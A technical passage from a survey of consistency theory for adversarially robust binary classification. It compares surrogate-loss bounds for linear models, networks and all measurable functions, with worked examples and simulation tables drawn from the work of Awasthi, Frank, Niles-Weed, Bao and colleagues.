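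If x is within γ of the origin, the adversary can move it to the origin, where a linear model's score is its bias b, whatever its weights are. So the model can classify x robustly only if b has the right sign, and its worst-case margin there is at most B. If B is much smaller than ρ, even the best model has a surrogate loss close to 1 on such inputs. The loss can't exceed 1, so a bad model's loss is at most slightly higher.

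For example, put all the data at the origin, with η = 0.9, ρ = 1 and B = 0.1. Only the bias matters.

| Model | ρ-margin risk | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| b = 0.1 (the best) | 0.91 | 0.1 |
| b = −0.1 | 0.99 | 0.9 |
| b = 0 | 1 | 1 |

The model with the wrong sign has a ρ-margin risk 0.08 above the minimum and a robust error 0.8 above the minimum. For the zero function, the differences are 0.09 and 0.9. In both cases the excess robust error is 10 times the excess ρ-margin risk, so no factor smaller than 10 would be valid for all distributions.

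Farther from the origin, the weights contribute to the worst-case score and the local factor 1/m(x) falls. The next table uses W = 1, γ = 0.1 and ρ = 1.

| Distance of x from the origin | Factor, B = 2 | Factor, B = 0.5 | Factor, B = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or less | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1.43 | 3.33 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The general theorem also applies to a single distribution. If all inputs are at least r from the origin, with r > γ, the same calculation gives the smaller factor ρ / min{B + W(r − γ), ρ}. For B = 0.1 and r = 0.6, this factor is 1.67 instead of 10. The difference matters in practice because the distribution-free bound has to cover inputs within γ of the origin, and a data set of images may contain none. In the ∞-norm, such an input must have every coordinate within γ of zero.

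With no bias, the factor is infinite. Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, studied such linear models with weight vectors of length 1. Their calibration analysis excludes inputs within γ of the origin, because no model has any regret there. Excluding those inputs still leaves the factor infinite, because just outside that region the best worst-case score, ‖x‖ − γ, can be arbitrarily close to zero. Bao and colleagues therefore consider inputs at least γ + a from the origin and require the minimum surrogate regret of a mistake to be positive for every a > 0. That minimum may shrink to zero as a does, which is compatible with calibration but not with a single constant for all inputs.

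### The choice of ρ

Awasthi and colleagues recommend choosing ρ no larger than B, which reduces the factor to 1. But this improvement is partly a change of units, because the ρ-margin loss of a score z equals the loss with ρ = 1 of the score z/ρ. Lowering ρ therefore has the same effect as scaling up every score, and the factor depends only on the ratio B/ρ.

In the example at the origin, reducing ρ from 1 to 0.1 cuts the factor from 10 to 1. It also raises the surrogate estimation error of the model with b = −0.1 from 0.08 to 0.8, so the bound on the model's robust estimation error stays at 0.8.

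A small ρ also makes the loss harder to minimise, because only margins between 0 and ρ give a non-zero gradient. As ρ approaches zero, the loss approaches the adversarial zero-one loss, which a surrogate is supposed to replace. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) point out in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* that the zero-one loss, taken as its own surrogate, has the tightest bound for any hypothesis class, but minimising it is NP-complete for many classes. A small constant in the bound is therefore not enough to recommend a loss.

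Their paper extends the ρ-margin bound to problems with more than two labels. This version doesn't involve B or Λ, but it requires the class to be symmetric and "locally ρ-consistent". Local ρ-consistency means that for every x, some model in the class keeps the scores of any two labels at least ρ apart and ranks the labels in the same order throughout the ball around x. Mao, Mohri and Zhong note that linear models and neural networks meet the condition for some ρ > 0. The bias limit still affects which values of ρ qualify. For example, if each label has its own linear score with a bias of at most 0.1 in absolute value, no two labels can be more than 0.2 apart at the origin. The condition then rules out any ρ above 0.2, whereas the binary bound allows a larger ρ but with a larger factor.

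### The network class

The three-row calculation of regrets uses only the symmetry of the class and the value of s(x), so it carries over to networks. Here s(x) is the largest value, over all networks in the class, of

the minimum over x′ within γ of x of Σⱼ uⱼ (wⱼ·x′ + b)₊.

In the factor, the smallest value of s(x) over all inputs takes the place of B. Awasthi and colleagues write that this quantity has no explicit expression, and they replace it with a simple lower limit. Set every input weight to zero, set b = B, and choose non-negative output weights that sum to Λ. Each hidden unit then outputs B for every input, so the network outputs the constant ΛB, which no perturbation can change. Hence s(x) ≥ ΛB everywhere, and

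robust estimation error ≤ (ρ / min{ΛB, ρ}) × (ρ-margin estimation error + ρ-margin gap) − robust gap.

This step does not weaken the distribution-free bound, even though it appears to discard whatever the input weights could add. At the origin each hidden unit outputs at most B, so no network scores more than ΛB there. The lowest score in the ball around the origin is at most the score at its centre. So s(0) is exactly ΛB, and this is the smallest value of s(x) over all inputs.

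In fact, s(x) has a closed form at every input. The point of the ball nearest the origin has norm max{‖x‖ − γ, 0}, and the cap on network scores at that point is

Λ(B + W max{‖x‖ − γ, 0}).

So s(x) can't exceed this value, an upper limit that Awasthi and colleagues also derive. A network with a single active hidden unit attains this limit. For ‖x‖ > γ, the unit has output weight Λ, bias B and an input weight vector w of norm W such that w·x = W‖x‖. A perturbation can lower w·x by at most γW, and the unit stays active on the whole ball. For ‖x‖ ≤ γ, the constant network attains the limit. The best worst-case score of the network class is therefore Λ times that of the linear class.

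The best score the class can achieve at a single input is simple because one unit is enough to achieve it, but this does not make a given network's worst-case score any easier to calculate.

Using only constant networks gives a looser bound than necessary when the data are away from the origin. Let Λ = 2, W = 1, B = 0.1, γ = 0.1 and ρ = 1. The distribution-free factor is 1/0.2 = 5. If every input is at least 0.6 from the origin, s(x) is at least 2 × (0.1 + 0.5) = 1.2, and the factor is 1.

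Larger output weights can make up for a small bias. With B = 0.1, raising Λ from 1 to 10 reduces the factor from 10 to 1. A larger Λ also allows more functions, which makes the estimation error harder to control with a finite sample, but the factor does not account for this difficulty.

In their 2021 study of calibration, Awasthi and colleagues used networks without a bias and limited the inputs to those with norm greater than γ, so that for each remaining input, some network is positive on the whole ball around it. As with linear models, this exclusion would not give a finite factor, because the best worst-case score is ΛW(‖x‖ − γ), which tends to zero as x approaches the excluded region. Adding a bias to the class in 2022 allowed inputs near the origin back in and gave s(x) a positive lower bound.

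### When the bound is trivial

Suppose that B ≥ ρ for linear models or ΛB ≥ ρ for networks. Then m(x) = 1 at every input, and the best conditional ρ-margin risk is min{η(x), 1 − η(x)}. This is also the best conditional risk for the adversarial zero-one loss. For either loss, the estimation error plus the gap equals the risk minus the average of the best conditional risks. The two averages are the same, so they cancel and leave

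robust error ≤ ρ-margin risk.

This inequality can be proved without any theory of consistency, because the supremum-based ρ-margin loss is never below the adversarial zero-one loss, and the same is therefore true of their averages. Awasthi and colleagues acknowledge this and call such cases trivial. They respond that the bound is still optimal in the sense of the tightness theorem, whose conditions the straight line T satisfies. But this optimality doesn't make the inequality more informative for any particular distribution.

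The trivial inequality alone doesn't explain why the ρ-margin loss is a better surrogate. The supremum-based hinge loss is also never below the adversarial zero-one loss, so the robust error is at most the hinge risk as well. The difference is in the lowest value that each surrogate can reach. With B ≥ 1, the best conditional hinge risk is 2 min{η(x), 1 − η(x)}, twice the best conditional robust error. Subtracting the average best risks from the two sides therefore gives

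robust estimation error + robust gap ≤ hinge estimation error + hinge gap + E[min{η(x), 1 − η(x)}].

The last term remains even if training is perfect. If the less likely label has probability 0.05 at every input and both gaps are zero, a model with the lowest possible hinge risk, 0.10, is guaranteed only a robust error of at most 0.10. A model with the lowest possible ρ-margin risk, 0.05, is guaranteed the best attainable robust error. When the labels are fair coin flips, the last term is ½, the same value as in the impossibility theorem for convex losses. The ρ-margin loss avoids this term because it lies above the adversarial loss and has the same best conditional risks.

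When B < ρ, the bound is no longer trivial, and it may be much stronger than the inequality between the two risks. Substituting the definitions of the gaps gives

robust error ≤ (ρ / B) × (ρ-margin risk − average best conditional ρ-margin risk) + E[min{η(x), 1 − η(x)}].

In the earlier example with data at the origin, η = 0.9, ρ = 1 and B = 0.1, the best model, b = 0.1, has a ρ-margin risk of 0.91. The trivial inequality therefore guarantees only that its robust error is at most 0.91. The class-specific bound subtracts the lowest surrogate risk in the class, which is also 0.91, and gives 10 × (0.91 − 0.91) + 0.1 = 0.1, the model's actual robust error.

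The bound depends on the class used in the analysis. The model b = 0.1 also belongs to the linear class with B = 1, and for that class the bound is only 0.91. For the ordinary zero-one loss, Awasthi and colleagues suggest choosing the B that gives the tightest bound for a fixed model. The same idea works here, but the calculation requires the label probabilities η(x), which are usually unknown.

A smaller class doesn't always help. Suppose all the data lie at distance 1 from the origin, with W = 1, B = 0.1, γ = 0.1, ρ = 1 and η = 0.9. Some model reaches a worst-case score of 1 at each input, so the best conditional ρ-margin risk is 0.1. For a model with ρ-margin risk 0.15, the distribution-free factor of 10 gives an upper bound of 10 × 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.6, while the trivial inequality gives 0.15. Both inequalities always hold, so one can use whichever gives the smaller bound.

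### A simulation of tightness

Awasthi and colleagues also tested their adversarial bounds on artificial data. The inputs are numbers between −1 and 1, and γ = 0.1. The distribution has three parts:

- With probability 1/16, the input is 1 and the label is −1.
- With probability 1/16, the input is −1 and the label is +1.
- With probability 7/8, the label is −1 and the input comes from a normal distribution with mean γ − σ and standard deviation σ, truncated to the interval from −1 to γ − σ.

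Awasthi and colleagues evaluated the fixed model h(x) = −5x using ten million independent samples. The surrogates were the supremum-based ρ-margin loss with ρ = 1, the hinge loss and the sigmoid loss with k = 1. The label is a deterministic function of the input, so the low-noise bounds for the hinge and sigmoid losses apply with a constant of 1 if B is large enough. All three bounds then take the form "robust error ≤ surrogate risk". They report that all three become tight as σ goes to 0.

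The two isolated points have worst-case margins of 4.5, so the model classifies them robustly and their surrogate losses are zero or nearly zero. The other inputs lie just below 0.1. The model labels almost all of them correctly when σ is small, but the adversary can move each one by 0.1, just past the decision boundary at 0, so their worst-case margins are slightly negative. The robust error is therefore 7/8, although the ordinary error is close to zero.

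At margins just below zero, all three surrogates are close to 1. One can calculate the risks directly:

| σ | Robust error | ρ-margin risk | Hinge risk | Sigmoid risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 1.66 | 1.48 |
| 0.01 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.954 | 0.953 |
| 0.001 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.883 | 0.883 |

The hinge risk is approximately (7/8)(1 + 9σ), so its gap from the robust error shrinks in proportion to σ. The sigmoid risk behaves similarly, but a gap of about 0.00003 remains as σ goes to 0 because the sigmoid loss stays slightly above zero at the isolated points. The ρ-margin risk equals the robust error for every σ because the ρ-margin loss is exactly 1 at any negative margin and 0 at a margin of 4.5.

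One distribution is enough to prove that a constant can't be smaller. For example, the last row of the table refutes the bound "robust error ≤ 0.9 × hinge risk", since 0.9 × 0.883 is about 0.79, which is less than the robust error in that row. The simulation can't show how close the bounds are on ordinary data, and its distribution was built so that nearly every margin falls where the surrogates agree with the adversarial loss. It also tests the bounds only in the trivial case where the factor ρ / min{B, ρ} is 1, so it provides no evidence about small values of B, and it involves no network. The single-input example with B = 0.1 tests the factor better and requires no sampling.

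The simulation also involves no training, which is unfortunate because the chosen model clearly illustrates the ρ-margin loss's zero-gradient problem. Moving the decision boundary to −0.5, as in h(x) = −5x − 2.5, would classify essentially all the data robustly when σ is small. But at h(x) = −5x every worst-case margin is either negative or far above ρ, so gradient descent starting there would not move. The hinge loss has a nonzero slope at negative margins, which would push the boundary in the right direction.

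Mao, Mohri and Zhong addressed this weakness in 2023 with a smooth loss for several labels. One step in its construction replaces the ρ-margin function with the exponential e^(−t/ρ), which is never smaller than the ρ-margin function and has no flat parts. They compared the new loss with TRADES, an established method of adversarial training, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. The perturbations could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. With the largest network, the new loss gave an average accuracy of 57.77% over three runs under a strong suite of attacks, against 57.05% for TRADES. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the figures were 31.05% and 29.93%.

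These gains are small but consistent, and they suggest that losses designed with H-consistency in mind can work on real images. The experiments used deep networks and a different loss, so they don't test the ρ-margin bounds for linear models or one-hidden-layer networks. The guarantee for the smooth loss is also weaker, because it compares the model's smooth risk with the lowest ρ-margin risk in the class, which may be below the lowest smooth risk. The bound on robust error can therefore stay above the best attainable value even when training minimizes the smooth loss exactly.

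## What the analysis over all measurable functions says

The bounds for linear models and networks contain minimizability gaps because they come from comparing models one input at a time. Frank and Niles-Weed instead allow any measurable function and study the whole distribution at once. They prove results without these gaps and determine exactly which supremum-based losses are consistent.

### The condition on the loss

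Let C*(η) be the lowest conditional surrogate risk that any score can reach when the label +1 has probability η:

C*(η) = inf over scores s of ηΦ(s) + (1 − η)Φ(−s).

As Frank and Niles-Weed (2023) proved in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, a supremum-based loss is consistent for the robust error on every distribution if and only if

C*(½) < Φ(0).

In other words, when both labels are equally likely, some score must have a lower expected loss than a score of zero. The theorem requires Φ to be continuous, non-negative and non-increasing, and to approach 0 as the margin grows. It holds for any distribution and for perturbations measured in any norm.

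| Loss | Φ(0) | C*(½) | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | no |
| Logistic | 1 | 1 | no |
| Sigmoid | 1 | 1 | no |
| ρ-margin | 1 | 0.5 | yes |
| Shifted sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(t − 1)) | 0.73 | 0.5 | yes |

The shifted sigmoid is one of the shifted odd losses that Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*.

In the class-specific analysis, an input whose two labels are equally likely also rules out convex losses. Both analyses therefore show that no convex loss is adversarially consistent for every distribution.

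The papers differ slightly in how they treat a score of zero. Awasthi and colleagues count it as a mistake for both labels. Meunier and colleagues object that under this convention the zero function makes convex losses inconsistent even without an adversary, which contradicts the classical theory. Frank and Niles-Weed count a score of zero as a prediction of −1, so when both labels are equally likely at every point, the zero function has robust error ½, the best possible value.

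Their counterexample therefore needs functions that change sign. Suppose that the inputs are uniform on a ball of radius r, that each label is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and that the adversary can move an input by up to 2r. Let fₙ be 1/n at the centre of the ball and −1/n everywhere else. The adversary can reach both values from any input, so fₙ has robust error 1. Its surrogate risk is Φ(−1/n), which tends to Φ(0) as n grows. If C*(½) = Φ(0), this limit is the lowest possible surrogate risk, so the surrogate risk of fₙ gets arbitrarily close to the minimum while its robust error stays at 1.

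### Duality in place of conditional risks

Meunier and colleagues show that, over all measurable functions, the best conditional risk at an input is the same with an adversary as without one, because a function that is constant on the ball around the input attains it. The average of these best risks therefore doesn't depend on γ, and everything that makes robust classification harder than ordinary classification is in the minimizability gap. This is the main objection to pointwise arguments, and Meunier and colleagues considered it premature to study H-consistency in the adversarial setting.

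In the earlier two-point example, with label −1 at 0, label +1 at 0.1 and γ = 0.1, the best conditional risk is 0 at both points, but the lowest robust error is ½.

Frank and Niles-Weed restore a pointwise calculation by letting the adversary move first. An attack shifts each data point by at most γ and keeps its label. (Formally, it moves the distribution of each label by at most γ in the ∞-Wasserstein distance, which measures the longest move needed to turn one distribution into another.) The learner then faces an ordinary classification problem on the shifted data. Write η′ for the probability of the label +1 at a shifted point. The duality theorem is

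lowest supremum-based risk = maximum over attacks of E[C*(η′)],

where the average is over the shifted data. The same equation holds for the lowest robust error, with min{η′, 1 − η′} in place of C*(η′). The learner thus gains nothing from seeing the attack before choosing a function.

In the two-point example, the adversary can move both points to 0.05. Both labels are equally likely there, so the lowest ordinary error is ½, which is the correct value. For the hinge loss, C*(½) = 1, so the lowest supremum-based hinge risk is 1.

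Pydi and Jog proved the duality theorem for the zero-one loss in 2021, assuming that the data have a density. Frank and Niles-Weed proved it for surrogate losses in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (2022), and their 2023 paper removes the density assumption from the zero-one version.

An attack is optimal if it attains the maximum. To prove consistency, take a sequence of functions whose supremum-based risk approaches the minimum, and fix an optimal attack for the surrogate. Duality forces two things to happen:

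- On the shifted data, the ordinary surrogate risk of the functions approaches its minimum.
- The attack becomes nearly the worst one possible against these functions, as measured by the surrogate loss.

If both statements also hold for the zero-one loss, the robust error approaches its minimum too. The statement about risk on the shifted data does hold for the zero-one loss, because the condition C*(½) < Φ(0) also makes Φ consistent for ordinary classification.

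The statement about the attack is harder to carry over because the zero-one loss jumps at a score of zero. Suppose the attack moves an input with label +1 to a point with score 0.001, while another point within reach has score −0.001. The surrogate losses at the two points are almost equal, so the attack nearly maximizes the surrogate loss. But it doesn't cause an error, while a slightly different attack would.

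The condition on Φ excludes this case by penalizing scores near zero. With the ρ-margin loss, any score between −ρ/2 and ρ/2 has a conditional risk at least ¼ above the minimum, whatever the label probability. Near-optimal functions therefore rarely take such scores on the shifted data. With the hinge loss, every score from −1 to 1 is optimal when both labels are equally likely, so an optimal function can have scores near zero.

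*The Consistency of Adversarial Training for Binary Classification* (2022), the first version of the work, concluded that every loss that is consistent for ordinary classification, including the hinge and logistic losses, is also consistent for the robust error when the data have a density. The proof checked that the functions were near-optimal on the shifted data but left out the requirement that the attack be nearly the worst one against them. The uniform distribution in the 2023 counterexample has a density, so the counterexample refutes the earlier theorem.

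### Equal optimal risks for the ρ-margin loss

For the ρ-margin loss, a much shorter argument gives a rate as well as consistency. It doesn't need duality.

Any measurable set A defines a function f that equals ρ on A and −ρ elsewhere. If f has the correct sign on the whole ball of radius γ around an input x with label y, its worst-case margin is ρ, and both the ρ-margin loss and the adversarial zero-one loss are 0. Otherwise the ball contains a point with margin −ρ, and both losses are 1. The two losses agree on every example, so the ρ-margin risk of f equals its robust error.

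Now let h be any measurable function, and let A be the set where h is positive. The function f has the correct sign wherever h does, so its robust error is no higher than that of h. Hence the lowest ρ-margin risk is at most the lowest robust error. It can't be smaller either, because the ρ-margin loss is never below the adversarial zero-one loss. The two optimal risks are therefore equal. Call their common value R*. Since the robust error of h is at most its ρ-margin risk,

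robust error of h − R* ≤ ρ-margin risk of h − R*.

So for every distribution and every measurable function, the robust excess error is at most the ρ-margin excess error, with constant 1 and no gap term. Frank and Niles-Weed state the same bound but use duality to show that the optimal risks are equal. The lowest conditional risk is min{η, 1 − η} for both losses, so the adversary solves the same maximisation problem in each case.

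Over all measurable functions, the ρ-margin loss and the adversarial zero-one loss have equal optimal risks and equal average best conditional risks, so their minimizability gaps are equal and cancel, though they don't vanish. In the two-point example, both gaps are ½.

Equal optimal risks are not enough without the inequality between the losses. Meunier and colleagues prove the same equality for a family of losses that includes the unshifted sigmoid 1/(1 + e^t), which fails the consistency condition. At margin zero that loss is ½, which is below the adversarial zero-one loss, so a function with scores close to zero can have a robust error of 1 and a surrogate risk of about ½.

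The proof depends on a function that jumps from −ρ to ρ at the boundary of A, which a model with bounded weights can't do. A linear model's score changes by at most W per unit of distance, and a network's by at most ΛW. A linear model therefore needs a distance of at least 2ρ/W to go from −ρ to ρ. With W = 1 and ρ = 1, this distance is 2, the full width of the input space.

For example, let x be uniform on 0.1 < |x| ≤ 1, let the label be the sign of x, and let γ = 0.1. The function that jumps from −1 to 1 at the origin has robust error 0 and ρ-margin risk 0. The linear model h(x) = x also has robust error 0, but its worst-case margin at x is only |x| − 0.1, so its ρ-margin risk is 0.55. The two optimal risks can therefore differ in a restricted class, and the argument fails.

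### Rates for other losses

The 2023 paper gives a rate only for the ρ-margin loss. Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, extends the analysis to other losses, including convex ones, under conditions on the data after an optimal attack.

The main theorem uses the Massart noise condition, which requires the probability of the label +1 to stay at least β away from ½ at almost every input. Frank imposes it on the shifted data. If some optimal attack for the surrogate satisfies it, and C*(½ − β) < Φ(0), then

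robust excess error ≤ K × surrogate excess error, with K = ((3 + √5)/2) / (Φ(0) − C*(½ − β)).

For losses that meet the consistency condition, β can be 0, and the bound then holds for every distribution. The shifted sigmoid in the table has K ≈ 11.3. The formula gives K ≈ 5.24 for the ρ-margin loss, but the short proof above gives 1, so the general constant is not always the best possible.

Convex losses require β > 0. For the hinge loss, C*(½ − β) = 1 − 2β, so K = (3 + √5)/(4β), or about 1.31/β. For the logistic loss, K is much larger when β is small, because the minimal conditional risk is nearly flat around η = ½.

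| β | K for the hinge loss | K for the logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| 0.25 | 5.24 | 13.9 |
| 0.1 | 13.1 | 90.1 |
| 0.05 | 26.2 | 362 |

The number (3 + √5)/2, about 2.62, comes from balancing two ways a function can be vulnerable at a point where it still has the right sign after the attack. Suppose the label is +1 and the score is positive at the shifted point but zero or negative somewhere else within reach. If the score at the shifted point is above some threshold, the surrogate loss there is well below its worst value on the ball, and this difference adds to the surrogate excess error. If the score is below the threshold, it is too close to zero to be near-optimal under the noise condition, which also adds to the surrogate excess error. Frank chooses the threshold so that both cases give the same constant.

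One of Frank's examples has inputs spread uniformly over the intervals from −1 − δ to −δ and from δ to 1 + δ. The label +1 has probability ¼ on the left interval and ¾ on the right one. If γ ≤ δ, the adversary can't move points from one interval past points from the other, and leaving the data unchanged is an optimal attack. The noise condition holds with β = ¼, so a hinge excess error of 0.02 guarantees a robust excess error of at most 0.105.

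Low noise in the original data is not enough. In the two-point example the labels are certain, so the original data satisfy the condition with β = ½. But after any optimal attack, the two labels are equally likely given the attacked point. A function that equals 0.01 below 0.05 and −0.01 at 0.05 and above has a supremum-based hinge risk of 1.01, just above the minimum of 1, but a robust error of 1. Frank leaves open which assumptions about the original data would ensure that the noise condition still holds after the attack.

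If the lowest robust error is zero, there is a simpler bound:

robust excess error ≤ surrogate excess error / Φ(0).

The analysis over all measurable functions applies to data in which points with different labels lie more than 2γ apart. The factor in the bound is 1 for both the hinge and logistic losses. The bound holds because the supremum-based loss is at least Φ(0) whenever the adversary succeeds, and the lowest surrogate risk is zero, since functions can take arbitrarily large scores with the correct sign.

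Frank's last theorem allows label probabilities arbitrarily close to ½ after the attack, provided they equal ½ with probability zero. For data with a density, this is the case in which the optimal robust classifier is essentially unique. Frank (2024) showed in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* that, for such data, convex losses that work in ordinary classification are consistent for the robust error exactly when this uniqueness holds.

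The bound depends on how much of the shifted data has nearly random labels. Let H(s) be the smallest concave function that is never below the probability that η′ lies within s of ½. For the hinge loss with excess error z, set s = z/6. As long as H(s) ≤ 1/(2e), about 0.18, the theorem gives

robust excess error ≤ z + 6√(2e H(s) ln(1/(2H(s)))).

The right-hand side tends to zero as z does, but slowly. If η′ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, H(s) = 2s. A hinge excess error of 0.001 then guarantees only that the robust excess error is at most 0.69, and lowering this bound below 0.1 requires a hinge excess error of about 0.00001. Some of this looseness comes from the proof. Frank describes the factor of 6 inside s as an artefact of the method and leaves open whether these bounds are optimal.

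Two overlapping normal distributions with equal variance, one for each label, show how the guarantee can fail. If γ is less than half the distance between their means, the optimal attack moves each distribution towards the other by γ. As γ approaches half the distance, the shifted distributions nearly coincide, so more labels become almost random and the bound weakens. When γ reaches half the distance, convex losses are no longer consistent.

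### From all functions to a trained model

The excess error bounds apply to a trained linear model or network, since each is a measurable function. However, they compare it with all measurable functions, and no learner searches that whole class. The surrogate excess error may therefore be large even after perfect training.

Frank and Niles-Weed addressed this in 2022 with a remark on restricted classes. Suppose that the lowest supremum-based ρ-margin risk in H is at most δ above the lowest over all functions. Then the constant-1 bound gives, for every h in H,

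robust estimation error ≤ ρ-margin estimation error + δ.

The robust estimation error is at most the robust excess error, which is at most the ρ-margin excess error. The ρ-margin excess error is the sum of the ρ-margin estimation error and the approximation error. A rich class with a small δ therefore has almost the same guarantee as the class of all functions.

For a small class, δ can make the bound useless. In the earlier example with all the data at the origin and B = 0.1, the best linear model has ρ-margin risk 0.91 and the best measurable function has 0.1, so δ = 0.81. The bound then shows only that this linear model's robust estimation error is at most 0.81, while the class-specific bound gives the true value, zero.

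Frank and Niles-Weed suggest that the term δ would be difficult to improve on. They cite the result of Awasthi and colleagues that no supremum-based loss with a continuous Φ is H-consistent for a certain class of linear models without a bias. That result rules out a guarantee that holds for every distribution with no extra term, but it doesn't rule out an extra term smaller than δ, such as the one in the example at the origin.

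Another bound in the 2022 paper assesses a single trained model without reference to its class, and it works for convex losses too. Move each data point to the place within its ball where the model h does worst. The robust error of h is then its ordinary error on the moved data. The lowest robust error of any function is at least the lowest ordinary error on the moved data, because the move is one of the attacks that the adversary could make. Applying the classical hinge bound to the moved data gives

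robust excess error of h ≤ supremum-based hinge risk of h − lowest ordinary hinge risk on the moved data.

In the two-point example, the constant function 1 has a hinge risk of 1. Every perturbation is equally bad for a constant, so we can move both points to 0.05, where the lowest ordinary hinge risk is also 1. The difference is zero, so no function has a lower robust error than this constant. For the function with values 0.01 and −0.01, the worst perturbations put the two labels on opposite sides of 0.05. The moved data are separable, so their lowest hinge risk is zero and the bound is 1.01.

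This bound avoids the comparison with an ideal class, but calculating it requires the lowest hinge risk on the moved data, which depends on the label probabilities of that data. Frank and Niles-Weed propose estimating the densities of the moved data, which is statistically hard when the inputs are images.

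## Does the minimizability gap empty the guarantee?

Because training cannot reduce the minimizability gap, a class-specific bound with a large gap allows a large robust error even after perfect training. The dispute over the value of such bounds dates to 2020, when the first calibration analysis of robust classification failed to account for the gap.

### How calibration was mistaken for consistency

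In the linear models that Bao and colleagues studied, which have weight vectors of length 1 and no bias, a perturbation can lower the margin by up to γ. The adversarial zero-one loss is therefore 1 when the ordinary margin is at most γ and 0 otherwise, so they could look for surrogates among ordinary margin losses, without a supremum. In their abstract, they defined a calibrated surrogate as one whose minimisation implies minimisation of the adversarial loss, but that is the definition of consistency, whereas calibration concerns one input at a time.

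Their definition of calibration also used the wrong benchmark. They compared a model's conditional risk at x with the lowest conditional risk of any model at any input, rather than the lowest at x. For example, no model in their class can score above 0.5 at an input of length 0.5, but the benchmark allowed scores up to 1. Their test for calibration therefore only required the sum Φ(t) + Φ(−t) to be larger at t = γ than at t = 1. Awasthi and colleagues proved that, for losses of this kind, the sum must be larger at γ than at every t in (γ, 1].

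With γ = 0.1, the shifted ramp loss min{1, max{0, (1.2 − t)/2}} passes the original test but fails the corrected one. Its values at t and −t sum to 1.2 for all t between 0 and 0.8, and to 1.1 at t = 1. At an input of length 0.5 with two equally likely labels, every available score has a conditional risk of 0.6, so the loss assigns a robust model the same risk there as a model that scores zero.

The more serious error was inferring consistency from calibration. Under Steinwart's 2007 theorem, calibration implies consistency if the surrogate and target losses are both minimizable. A loss is minimizable if, for any tolerance, a single model in the class comes within that tolerance of the best conditional risk at every input. Its minimizability gap is then zero. Awasthi and colleagues pointed out that robust classification losses are not minimizable in general, so the theorem does not apply.

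Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2021) rewrote the whole paper in *Corrigendum to: Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, correcting the definition and withdrawing the consistency claim. In their simulations on two data sets, calibrated losses appeared to be consistent even though the conditions that Awasthi and colleagues had found sufficient did not hold. They describe fully characterising consistency in this setting as an open problem.

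Awasthi and colleagues go too far in writing that some of the earlier calibration results "do not bear any significance". Calibration is necessary for consistency. The two are the same when all the data lie at a single input, so a loss that isn't calibrated fails on some distribution of this kind. This requirement rules out many losses, but meeting it doesn't show that a loss is consistent.

### No continuous loss works for every distribution

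Awasthi and colleagues ruled out any other justification for Bao and colleagues' claim by proving that, for these linear models, no continuous margin loss is H-consistent on every distribution. The earlier impossibility result for supremum-based losses follows, because for these models such a loss is Φ(y w·x − γ), a continuous function of the ordinary margin.

Continuity matters because a continuous loss cannot jump at γ, so it depends on how far each margin is above or below γ, while the robust error depends only on whether the margin is above γ. Rotating the weight vector moves a few points across γ and changes the margins of most others.

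In the first simulation, inputs are spread uniformly around the unit circle, with γ = √2/2 (about 0.71). The label is always +1 on the right half of the circle and always −1 in the lower-left quarter. In the upper-left quarter, it is −1 with probability ¾. A linear model is robustly correct on a +1 point only if the point is within 45° of its weight vector, and on a −1 point only if the point is within 45° of the opposite direction. The best weight vector is therefore at 45°, where these arcs cover the upper-right and lower-left quarters, whose labels are certain. Its robust error is 0.5.

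Awasthi and colleagues minimised four losses, each shifted by 0.2, and estimated all risks from ten million samples.

| Loss | Angle of the weight vector | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 45.0° | 0.5000 |
| Shifted hinge | 8.1° | 0.5257 |
| Shifted ramp | 7.4° | 0.5263 |
| Shifted sigmoid | 7.6° | 0.5261 |
| Shifted logistic | 8.1° | 0.5258 |

One can check the hinge result by hand. No score exceeds 1 in absolute value, so the shifted hinge loss max{0, 1.2 − t} is linear over all possible margins. Minimising it means maximising the average margin, and the best weight vector points in the direction of the average of y·x. Integrating around the circle gives the direction (7, 1), or 8.1°.

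Minimizing any of the four losses gives a direction about 37° from the best one, but the robust error rises by only 0.026 because the labels in the wrongly included arc are still right three times out of four. The simulation therefore demonstrates inconsistency, but not a large increase in error. It also contradicts a simulation in the 2020 paper, in which Bao and colleagues miscalculated the lowest robust error. They assumed that the model with the lowest overall risk is also the best model at every input, the same mistake as in their consistency claim.

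The theorem shows that each loss it covers fails on some distribution, which may depend on the loss. It leaves open whether a loss can work on a particular distribution, or whether one can tune ρ to the data.

### Conditions that restore consistency

Awasthi and colleagues also identified distributions on which calibrated losses are consistent. An ordinary margin loss is consistent if some models in H have robust error arbitrarily close to zero and some model in H attains the lowest surrogate risk that any function can. If the best model in H only comes close to that risk, the guarantee weakens gradually. For linear models, the requirement on robust error is milder. Some linear model must have the lowest robust error of any measurable function, but that error need not be zero.

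These conditions make the gaps zero. If the lowest robust error in H is zero, so is the robust gap. For an ordinary margin loss, the lowest risk over all functions is the average of the lowest conditional risks. A model in H that attains it therefore has the lowest conditional risk at almost every input, which makes the surrogate gap zero.

A second simulation tests whether the condition on the surrogate is necessary. The points with label +1 lie on a vertical segment with first coordinate 0.109 and second coordinate between 0 and 0.994. The points with label −1 are their mirror images through the origin. With γ = 0.1, the weight vector (1, 0) gives every point a margin of 0.109 and has robust error 0.

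| Loss | Angle of the weight vector | Surrogate risk | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted hinge | 77.6° | 0.6907 | 0.0781 |
| Shifted ramp | 77.6° | 0.3454 | 0.0781 |
| Shifted sigmoid | 77.3° | 0.4247 | 0.0777 |
| Shifted logistic | 76.4° | 0.8078 | 0.0763 |
| max{0, 0.05 − t} | 30° | 0 | 0.0111 |
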